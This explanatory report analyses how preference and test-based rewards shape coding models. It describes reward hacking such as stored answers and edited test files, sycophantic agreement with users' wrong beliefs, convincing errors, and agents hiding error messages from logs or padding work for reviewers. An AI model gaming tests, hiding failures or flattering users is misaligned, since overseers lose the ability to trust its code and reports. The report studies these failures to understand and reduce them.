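# Do human preference signals teach coding models to please reviewers rather than write correct code?

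## How human judgements and test runs become rewards for code

A coding model is a large language model, a program that generates text one fragment at a time, which people use to write and repair software. Its developers first train it to imitate a large body of text and code by predicting what comes next. They then train it with rewards. The model writes an answer, a procedure gives the answer a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, most scores are either preference rewards, which come from people's choices and ratings or from a second model trained to predict them, or execution rewards, which come from running the code and checking what it does.

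People can approve code that does not work, and code can pass its tests without doing its job. A fair answer to whether preference rewards in particular teach models to please reviewers at the expense of correct code depends on how human judgements and test runs are each turned into rewards.

A small example helps. Someone asks for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers, and the model writes:

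```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

This function sorts the list in ascending order and returns the second item from the end. It correctly returns 2 for `[1, 2, 3]` and 7 for `[9, 4, 7]`. For `[5, 5, 3]`, the sorted list is `[3, 5, 5]`, so it returns 5 instead of 3. Using `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` fixes this by removing duplicates before sorting.

A model can pick up a slip like this before reward training, while it is learning by imitation. Imitation usually starts with pretraining on a huge general corpus, followed by supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of answers of the kind the developers want. Pretraining in particular trains the model to reproduce what is common, rather than what is good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should know the usual programming mistakes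 so that it can correct them, but should favour the rarer high-quality code in its training data when it writes its own. Reward training is supposed to teach the model that preference.

### Scoring code by what people choose

Training a model on a preference reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The best-known version is OpenAI's. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next the contractors ranked the model's own outputs on some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally the team trained the language model to score highly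 on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, where the reward model scored the answers instead of the contractors.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected workers' choices during live chats. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one. The instructions said that "lying isn't helpful", but workers did little fact-checking, as the researchers had expected, and often preferred replies containing web links that led nowhere. On a sample of comparisons, the researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time. This is understandable, since checking is slow and the workers were judging ordinary conversation. But the duplicate bug is harder to expose than a dead link, which takes only one click.

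A pile of choices is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts the results of pairwise contests into ratings. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The predicted chance that people will prefer one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means people are predicted to choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Developers fit the reward model by making the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$ over the dataset.

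Now suppose that 100 hurried readers compare the buggy `sorted(xs)[-2]`, presented with a confident sentence of explanation, against the correct `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, presented with none, and 70 pick the buggy version. The fitted gap is $\ln(70/30)$, about 0.85, in favour of the wrong program, because the formula has no term for whether the code works. If the readers had tried `[5, 5, 3]` before choosing, the gap would have favoured the correct program. The quality of a preference reward for code therefore depends largely on how much readers check the code before choosing.

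The last step is to raise the score without letting the model wander off. Writing $\pi$ for the language model in training (the "policy") and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model it started from, the objective in Rafailov and colleagues' notation is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old one's, and $\beta$ the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from. It can be very light. Bai and colleagues set theirs to 0.001 and thought it might be unnecessary altogether.

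Four algorithms come up often, usually by their initials. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), raises reward in small steps by removing the incentive for any single update to shift the model's probabilities beyond a set ratio. DPO (direct preference optimisation), from Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues derived from the psychology of gains and losses in *KTO* (2024), needs only a yes-or-no label on each answer, not pairs. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average, so it doesn't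 need the extra network that PPO trains as a baseline. PPO and GRPO can use numerical rewards from any source, and developers can build DPO's pairs or KTO's labels from test results as easily as from opinions, so the algorithm's name doesn't show which kind of reward a model learned from.

### Scoring code by running it

An execution reward replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the now common name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", kept the RLHF objective, including the drift penalty, but replaced the learned score with a verification function. For code, the verifier is normally a set of unit tests, which are small programs that call the function being tested on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one.

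There are two usual ways to turn test results into a number. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, write $s_k$ for the outcome of test $k$, 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and define the pass rate over $K$ tests as

$$r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k .$$

Developers can use $r$ itself as the reward, which gives partial credit, or pay 1 only when $r = 1$ and 0 otherwise.

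For example, two simple tests might use the lists `[1, 2, 3]` and `[9, 4, 7]`, while a hidden suite contains those two tests and adds `[5, 5, 3]`, `[2, 8, 8, 1]` and `[-1, -4, -4]`. Besides the buggy function and the correct one, a third program could store the answers to the two simple tests and return nothing for any other list.

| Program | Hurried reader | Two simple tests | Hidden suite, all or nothing | Hidden suite, pass rate |
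|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sorted(xs)[-2]` | accepts | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | accepts | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| stored answers | rejects | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

A glance is enough to reject the stored answers and not enough to catch the duplicate bug. The two simple tests catch neither.

I invented the details of the buggy function, but this kind of bug is real. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows a function that ChatGPT wrote to return the sorted common elements of two lists. The function sorts them, then converts the result to a set, which loses the order. It looks right, and it passed all its tests in HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 programming tasks. Liu and colleagues built a tool, EvalPlus, that generates many more inputs and compares each program's output with that of a reference solution. It raised HumanEval's average from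 9.6 tests per task to 764. Across 26 models, measured success fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each task, and two open models that had ranked no better than ChatGPT moved ahead of it. A second benchmark, MBPP, originally had even fewer tests. *CodeChat-Eval* (2026) reports an average of three per task, compared with 105 after the same treatment. These benchmarks are used to evaluate models, not to train them, but training rewards based on test suites like the original ones would reinforce the same mistakes.

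GRPO computes each program's adjustment by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If the model samples four programs, two correct and two with the duplicate bug, all four pass the two simple tests and earn 1. None is above average, so the model does not change. With the hidden suite, scored all or nothing, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the adjustments are +1, +1, −1, −1, which is the desired result. If one of the correct programs is replaced with one that crashes, the simple tests give rewards of 1, 1, 1, 0. Each passing program then gets an adjustment of about +0.58 and the crashing one gets −1.73, so training strengthens each buggy program as much as the correct one.

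Li and colleagues found that partial credit, which rewards a program for the share of tests it passes, did not reliably improve final performance over all-or-nothing rewards, partly because a high pass rate is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to the large share of easy tests in the suites. For 53% of the problems in one competition-style dataset, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for the model before training. A program can score well on such a suite and still be wrong. `sorted(xs)[-2]` fails to find the second-largest distinct value when the largest is repeated, but it scores 0.98 if only two of 100 test lists have such a tie.

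A model can read visible tests while it works, and sometimes edit them, but it can neither see nor change hidden tests. Visible tests are useful, and human programmers run them routinely, but they also make the stored-answers program possible. Hiding a test does not make it better at catching bugs, so the two simple tests would miss the duplicate bug whether or not the model had seen them.

A reviewer or test suite produces a false positive when it accepts wrong code and a false negative when it rejects correct code. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) notes that, during training, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives punish correct behaviour. The running example can also produce a false negative, because the request never said what to do with `[4, 4]`, which has no second distinct value. A test that expects `None` will fail a sensible program that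 raises an error. The Qwen Team, which makes training tasks out of real changes to software projects on GitHub, found tests that required a typo in the output and instructions that referred to private Slack discussions. Its pipeline splits each accepted change into the repair and the tests that came with it, then confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This shows only that the tests can distinguish the old code from one particular repair, so the team built a second, model-based judge to check whether the tests match the instruction.

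I therefore don't agree with the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) that verifiable rewards eliminate the subjectivity of RLHF. Somebody still decided which inputs to test and what the right answers were. They made those judgements earlier, once per task instead of once per answer, and the scoring after that is at least consistent.

*CodeRL* (2022) trained a code model on unit-test signals within months of OpenAI's paper on human feedback. But RLHF shaped the chat assistants that followed, and execution rewards became central only later. *Tulu 3* added verifiable rewards as a further stage after preference training, mainly for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then used verifiable rewards to develop its model's reasoning ability. It scored competition programs against predefined test cases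 and used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because the team had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. By 2026, Li and colleagues called reinforcement learning from unit tests a standard recipe. The Qwen Team still trains models on users' reactions on real-world tasks, because it argues that unit tests "cover only a thin layer of intent".

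### Convincing errors, sycophancy and cheating on tests

The complaint that a coding model has learned to please conflates at least three failures, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others. Released models also make it hard to identify the cause of a failure, because most have been through imitation, preference training and training on test results, in proportions their makers seldom publish, and any of these could have produced it. The cleanest experiment trains copies of one starting model on different rewards, keeps everything else equal, and scores all the copies with tests that no reward used.

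A convincing error is wrong code, or a wrong claim about code, that a reviewer is likely to accept, such as `sorted(xs)[-2]` with a note saying that it handles every list. There is good reason to think preference rewards can favor such errors. Bai and colleagues had their reward model score two replies about American presidential elections, one that admitted ignorance and a fluent, detailed one with subtle mistakes, and it scored the fluent one far higher. However, people had written both replies, and the reward model had learned only from machine-written text, so the case may be unrepresentative. Even taken at face value, it shows a fault in the reward model's scoring but doesn't show that a model trained on those scores would make convincing errors.

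To show that preference training teaches a model to please reviewers, a study would need to find that reviewers' approval rises more than correctness during training, and that reviewers accept a larger share of the incorrect programs than they did before. That share can also rise because the model is getting better at coding, since it will stop making crude mistakes first and the remaining ones will be harder to spot. The comparison therefore has to use the same tasks and preferably the same kinds of bug.

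A fall in correctness is not enough to show that a model has learned to please reviewers either. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. This is very direct evidence that a preference-style reward can reduce a model's programming skill. But the preferences behind that reward came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, and covered questions that did not involve reasoning. We also can't tell from the result whether the new failures were more persuasive than the old ones. The model might simply have got worse at contests. In contrast, Bai and colleagues applied RLHF from ordinary conversation to models already fine-tuned on code, and the models' HumanEval scores rose. This evidence is also indirect, because the benchmark still used its thin original tests and nobody had been choosing between programs,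 but it does rule out the idea that preference training always makes code worse.

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated or implied belief when the belief is wrong. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure `sorted(xs)[-2]` covers everything, can you confirm?" when the code mishandles duplicates. A sycophantic model says yes, even though it would have found the bug without the user's remark. To measure this, researchers can pose the same task with and without the mistaken remark and count how often a right answer becomes wrong. To attribute the sycophancy to the preference reward, they would have to show that the count rises when a copy of the model goes through preference training, that the people who made the choices favoured agreement over accuracy, and ideally that the rise shrinks when those choices are removed and the training is repeated. Some apparent cases are not sycophancy.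 A user whose lists never contain duplicates may want `sorted(xs)[-2]`, and supplying it is reasonable. The model would be sycophantic if it added that the function handles duplicates.

Cheating on tests is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing the task the reward's designers intended. Examples include the stored-answers program and editing the test file, or the program that runs it, until everything passes. *The Verification Horizon* classes reward hacking as a special kind of false positive. An ordinary false positive, like the duplicate bug, slips through a gap in the tests, while a hack exploits something the model could see or reach. The execution reward seems the obvious cause, because a model gains nothing by defeating tests if none are run during training.

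Preference rewards could still produce cheating indirectly if reviewers approve code based on an "all tests passed" report. Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model: one on approvals from reviewers who see only the report, one on approvals from reviewers who see every changed file, and one on the test results themselves. They would then count how often each copy tampers with tests it can reach. More tampering under the report-only reviewers than under those who see the files would indicate that approving code without looking at it is the cause. If only the copy trained on test results tampered, that would indicate that preference rewards don't cause this kind of cheating.

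## What theory predicts when a model is trained to pass a flawed check

Researchers can calculate part of the expected outcome of such experiments without training anything, if they know which answers a model already gives, how often it gives each one and what score each would earn. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) did this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for models that agree with users' false beliefs. Their argument also applies to code, because it works for any unwanted behaviour.

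### How a reward changes what a model writes

The starting point is the usual training objective, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues write the price of drifting as $1/\beta$ instead of $\beta$, so from here on a larger $\beta$ means stronger training. If the training algorithm solves this problem perfectly, the new model's probabilities are

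$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model and $Z$, the starting model's average of $e^{\beta r}$, makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and rescales.

Training can turn a moderate preference among reviewers into something the model does almost every time. The hurried readers preferred the buggy `sorted(xs)[-2]` to the correct version by 70 to 30, which gave it a reward 0.85 higher. If the model starts out writing the two versions equally often, training at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the buggy one by 7/3, so the model writes it 70% of the time, as often as the readers chose it. The model writes the buggy version 84% of the time at $\beta = 2$ and 93% at $\beta = 3$.

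For behaviour in general, let $g$ be 1 for an answer that shows the behaviour and 0 for one that does not. The new frequency of the behaviour is the starting model's average of $g\,e^{\beta r}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old frequency leaves the central result, Theorem 1:

$$\text{change in frequency} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}.$$

The covariance is over the starting model's own answers, and $Z$ is always positive. So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries with the weight, which means that answers showing it carry larger weights, on average, than answers that don't. Written out, the change is

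$$\frac{p_1\, p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of answers with and without the behaviour, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights in the two groups.

The product $p_1 p_0$ is small when the model almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model which is sure of its facts, whatever the user believes, will change little. This holds for moderate training, but strong training can make even a rare behaviour common unless its starting probability is exactly zero. Suppose one answer in 10,000 uses a trick that earns a reward of 1, and all the others earn 0. At $\beta = 2$ the trick appears about seven times in 10,000. At $\beta = 10$ it appears 69% of the time.

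When training is weak, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so the condition reduces to comparing mean rewards. The behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. For example, if agreeing answers always score 1, and one correction in ten scores 5 while the rest score 0, agreement has the higher mean, 1 against 0.5. At $\beta = 0.2$ agreement becomes more common, but at $\beta = 0.5$ it declines despite its higher mean, because of the rare high-scoring corrections.

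### Where a tilt towards agreement comes from

A preference reward is learned from people's choices between answers. Only mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it, show how people value agreement against correction, so any bias toward agreement has to come from these pairs. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias as the average log-odds that people pick the agreeing answer in a mixed pair. They prove that if people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model and there are enough choices, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

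A majority for agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will favour it, because raters' strong rejection of the worst agreeing answers can outweigh their mild preference for the rest. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons. But the log-odds of winning are +0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the bad one, which average to about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

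Raters may favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, people who rate answers to their own prompts should produce more sycophantic models than independent raters do. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. The effect could arise when a developer misdiagnoses a bug and then rates the model's explanation of it.

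Researchers measured how often reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took questions from datasets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user, for instance a wrong guess in the question or an "Are you sure?" after the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any mistake. Three small public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had the higher average score.

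In a second test, Shapira and colleagues sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward (best-of-N sampling). As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others, as the theory implies.

I find the result about direction more convincing than the 30–40% figure. Different instructions produced the two groups of answers, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment, so the reward models may have been responding partly to tone. One sample prompt is a question about the model's favourite colour, where there is nothing to correct. More importantly for this report, the questions were about facts rather than code. The percentage could be higher or lower for code, because reviewers can run a program to check it but may find a subtle bug much harder to see than a false fact.

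A developer who can measure the tilt can also cancel it. Subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The average weight of those answers falls from $m_1$ to $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1$. Agreement stays at its old frequency when the two groups have equal average weights, so $e^{-\beta\lambda} m_1 = m_0$, which gives

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

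Shapira and colleagues proved that this penalty yields the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all models that agree no more than the starting model did. The penalty therefore changes the rest of what the model learned from the preferences as little as possible. The researchers did not train a model with it.

The penalty depends on a detector that can recognise, during training, when the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. Users often only imply what they believe, and a neutral reply can be hard to tell from a soft endorsement. The detector is therefore another flawed check, and training favours the kinds of endorsement that it misses and so does not penalise.

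### The same formula applied to code

Now suppose the unwanted behaviour is a convincing error. On some task, 40% of a model's programs are correct, 10% contain convincing errors and 50% contain obvious ones, and $\beta = 2$. These numbers, and the rewards that go with them, are only illustrative.

A reviewer scores correct programs 0.9, convincing errors 0.8 and obvious errors 0.2. If r is the score, the weights $e^{2r}$ are 6.05, 4.95 and 1.49. Multiplying them by the starting shares gives 2.42, 0.50 and 0.75, and dividing by the total of 3.66 gives the new shares. For comparison, a weak test suite accepts both correct programs and convincing errors, while a strong suite accepts only correct programs.

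| Reward (correct / convincing / obvious) | Correct | Convincing errors | Obvious errors | Convincing share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| Reviewer (0.9 / 0.8 / 0.2) | 66% | 14% | 20% | 40% |
| Weak tests (1 / 1 / 0) | 70% | 18% | 12% | 60% |
| Strong tests (1 / 0 / 0) | 83% | 3% | 14% | 17% |

Training on the reviewer's scores makes the model much better at the task, but it also makes convincing errors more common, even though the reviewer scores them below correct code. They become more common whenever their weight exceeds the average weight of the other answers. Obvious errors lower that average, so at $\beta = 2$ any score above about 0.63 is enough. The model can therefore write correct code more often while its remaining errors become more deceptive. If each score is also the chance that the reviewer accepts the program, the share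 of wrong programs accepted rises from 30% to 44%.

Weak tests have the same flaw. In this example, they leave a more deceptive set of errors than the reviewer does. The same reviewer, who took no part in the training, would accept 56% of them. This result depends on the weak tests scoring convincing errors a full point above obvious ones, compared with 0.6 for the reviewer, and on the assumption that the same bugs get past both, so it doesn't show that tests are worse than reviewers in general. The stored-answers program is an exception to that assumption, because it passes the two simple tests but fools no reader. Strong tests reduce both kinds of error in the same proportion, so the mix doesn't change.

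If learning to please the reviewer means that approval rises more than correctness, the model trained on the reviewer's scores has not learned to please. Its approval rises 20 points, from 54% to 74%, and its correctness rises 26 points, from 40% to 66%.

The outcome is different if the reviewer slightly prefers the convincing errors, perhaps because they come with more confident explanations. If the scores are swapped, so that correct programs get 0.8 and convincing errors 0.9, correctness still rises to 59% at $\beta = 2$. It peaks at 68% near $\beta = 5$, then falls to 35% by $\beta = 20$, lower than before training. Approval rises throughout, so anyone who checked the model early would see both improving together.

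A penalty is of limited use against convincing errors, because it needs a detector that recognises the errors the reviewer misses, and a developer who had such a detector could simply use it as the reward. With such a detector and the original reviewer, the formula gives $\lambda \approx 0.17$, which holds convincing errors at 10% of programs and raises correctness to 69%. If the detector recognised only half of these errors, the other half would still grow, from 5% of all programs to about 7%.

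With weak tests, correct programs and convincing errors earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 4 to 1 however strong the training, and correctness can never exceed 80%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) had already described this ceiling for a method without training, in which a model writes programs until one passes the tests. More attempts raise the chance of a pass, but they don't lower the chance that a passing program is wrong. On HumanEval and MBPP, weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

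*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tracked the share of wrong programs among rewarded ones during training. Zhang used GRPO to train small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 MBPP tasks. One copy was rewarded on the few original tests, and another on the extra tests in the benchmark's extended version. In the main model trained on the original tests, programs that passed those tests but failed the extra ones made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share did not grow in runs twice as long with two other models either. A steady share is what theory says should happen when wrong programs that pass the tests earn the same reward as correct ones, and the untrained models were already making the same kinds of mistake.

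The weak tests also did little harm, since the copy trained on them finished only 0.2 percentage points behind on unseen tasks. This may be partly because many of the supposed false positives were not wrong. Zhang's audit found real bugs in about half of those from the main model, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. There was still some pressure towards bad code, because in 12–14% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so GRPO had only those to reinforce. These were small models on short tasks, and the result may not hold for larger ones.

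The errors did become more convincing when an AI judge replaced the reviewer. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a model answer grade-school maths questions, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its verdicts. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 91%. This inflation disappeared when Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the true answer, so the judge's verdicts were the cause.

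Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without working through the problem, and this matters for how far the result extends. The gap between pass rate and accuracy is

$$(1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \text{FPR} \;-\; \text{accuracy} \times \text{FNR},$$

where FPR is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and FNR the share of right answers that it rejects. The gap can't exceed the model's error rate. A model that is right 84% of the time can mislead its judge on at most 16% of answers, and when Zhou let the model reason step by step, starting from about that accuracy, the gap was 9 points. Even so, the experiment counts against a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that supervision by models might avoid the biases of human raters. It may avoid those particular biases, but a model that judges plausibility has the same basic flaw.

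A rival theory is more optimistic about flawed checks. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO as a kind of natural selection among answers. Its direction depends on a single number,

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

where TPR is the share of correct answers that the check accepts. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors in the check only slow this down. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on Python tasks, in which the researchers corrupted the rewards artificially, showed the predicted switch at $J = 0$.

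The weak tests in the example start with $J = 0.83$, which suggests that training will produce nearly perfect code, yet correctness stops at 80%. The optimistic prediction fails here because it assumes that the check is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, whereas the weak tests accept every convincing error and no obvious one. As obvious errors disappear, the false-positive rate among the remaining errors climbs towards 1, $J$ falls towards zero, and learning stalls. With the reviewer who prefers convincing errors, $J$ starts at 0.48 and crosses zero exactly where correctness peaks. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, so the theories are compatible. Measuring a check only once, before training, is therefore not enough to show that it will stay as good.

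*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows this pattern in arithmetic. Random errors in the check only delayed learning. When the check also accepted answers close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and improvement stalled. Another check accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly put it in front of sound reasoning, and performance levelled off below its potential. When the word was "python", the model began writing code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The check did not reward made-up results directly, but they became more common because they covaried with the word that earned the reward.

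### When reviewers see only part of the work

So far, the reviewer could see the whole program. But many coding models now work as agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, and a reviewer may see only a log or a closing summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what RLHF teaches in that case. In their analysis, the reviewer infers what happened from what is visible and tends to choose the run that seems to have gone better, so the reward model learns how good a run looks to the reviewer.

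For any model,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate},$$

where the last two terms are the average amounts by which the reviewer overrates and underrates its runs. Compare a model that is best by appearances, but not in truth, with one that is best in truth, but not by appearances. The first has the higher apparent value and the lower true value. So either its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate must be smaller. Lang and colleagues call the larger overestimate "deceptive inflation" and the smaller underestimate, bought at the cost of real performance, "overjustification". Their theorem is that at least one of them must occur, provided that what happened fully determines what the reviewer sees.

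They illustrate both with an agent that installs software. In one case, the agent can keep error messages out of the log. If the reviewer takes a log with no messages as a fairly good sign, hiding a failure earns a higher reward than showing it. A more suspicious reviewer removes that incentive but can create another. In the other case, a successful installation leaves no message by default, and a suspicious reviewer assumes that the agent skipped the step. The agent then learns to produce long logs that the reviewer would rather not read. A coding agent that pads its work with needless tests and lengthy summaries might be doing the same, pleasing its reviewer while wasting the reviewer's time, even though its code could be correct.

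The argument also applies to DPO, because it learns from the same choices. Developers could try to correct for what reviewers can't see by modelling how reviewers form their beliefs. This led to the best behaviour in three of four toy versions of the installation task. In the fourth, how much the reviewer minded the agent suppressing error messages couldn't be inferred from the reviewer's choices, because a successful installation looked the same in the log either way. Showing reviewers more of the work is a more direct remedy, though it takes more of their time.

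### What the idealised assumptions leave out

The theory predicts the direction of a change better than its size, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. The drift penalty of 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used corresponds to $\beta = 1{,}000$, at which the formula would put almost all the probability on the highest-scoring answers. In practice, training stops well short of that, so how far a model moves also depends on how long it trains and how fast it learns.

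The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit that is rewarded on one task can therefore spread to tasks where it brings no reward, and so can an improvement in skill. The formula also assumes a fixed reward, but in practice developers repair tests and collect new comparisons once they notice a problem. Lang and colleagues model reviewers as more consistent than real people, which they consider an optimistic assumption.

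Above all, the rewards in the code example are guesses. Convincing errors would eventually drive out correct code if reviewers score them above correct programs, but would only outlast obvious errors if reviewers score them below. Finding out how reviewers score them requires observing people judge code.

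## How people judge code they did not write

Whether reviewers score convincing errors above or below correct code depends a good deal on how carefully they check. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured how well careful reviewers judge code. They showed 18 developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, pairs of short Python programs and asked them to choose one from each pair. In 660 of the pairs, one program was a human-written reference solution and the other was a language model's attempt that had failed EvalPlus's enlarged test suites. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. The developers could test the programs by hand, and each spent an average of 6.8 minutes per pair.

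The developers scored 84.9% on correctness. That score counts a pair as half right when they saw no difference, so it doesn't distinguish wrong choices from ties. We can calculate how often each occurred from the published margins, and the same calculation works for other pairs that differed in speed or security.

| Difference between the programs | Chose the better one | Saw no difference | Chose the worse one |
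|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Speed | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 22.8% | 73.9% | 3.3% |

When the developers missed a bug, they usually thought the two programs equally good. They preferred the wrong program in only about 6% of pairs. With ties split evenly, they favoured correct code by 84.9 to 15.1, a Bradley–Terry gap of about 1.7. The hurried readers favoured the buggy `sorted(xs)[-2]` by half that gap. A reward learned from reviewers like the developers would mostly favour programs that work.

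The ties are more worrying than the outright mistakes because they let comments, formatting or luck decide the score. In the security pairs, a security analyser had flagged one program and passed the other, yet the developers saw no difference three times out of four. Nobody reported low confidence in any category, so asking the raters how sure they were would not have identified the bad ratings.

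The set-up probably inflated the developers' accuracy too. Every correct program came from a person and every wrong one from a model, so a reviewer who recognised the human style could choose correctly without finding the bug. The programs were short, but checking them still took 23.4 person-minutes per pair across all categories, or $6.10 at California's minimum wage. At that rate, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in OpenAI's ranking data would take nearly 13,000 hours and cost about $200,000. A large AI company could easily afford that, but a coding agent's changes can run to hundreds of lines and would take longer to check.

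### What running the code adds

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website that makes checking code easier. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer, and the site runs both programs and shows the results together. The visitor can click through a web page or play a game that the models made, edit the code and run it again, then vote for one answer, a tie or "both bad". Visitors were unpaid and worked at their own pace, and 15 volunteer experts joined them. In five months the site collected over 14,000 conversations from more than 500 internet addresses. The researchers dropped conversations that had fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, which left about 4,700 votes.

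The BigCodeReward benchmark uses these votes to test 15 language models as judges. Each judge had to predict each vote, first from the code alone and then from the code and the results of running it, such as text logs and screenshots. The table gives the percentage of votes that each of four judges predicted correctly.

| Judge | All tasks, code only | All tasks, with results | Problem solving, code only | Problem solving, with results |
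|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 52.2 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 43.8 | 57.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 57.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 54.5 |

Seeing the results helped 13 of the 15 judges. The two exceptions, both InternVL models, got worse at every kind of visual task but better at problem solving, where the output is more often text. They may have misread the screenshots. Even the best judge disagreed with a third of the votes, so a reward model used in place of these voters would add many errors of its own.

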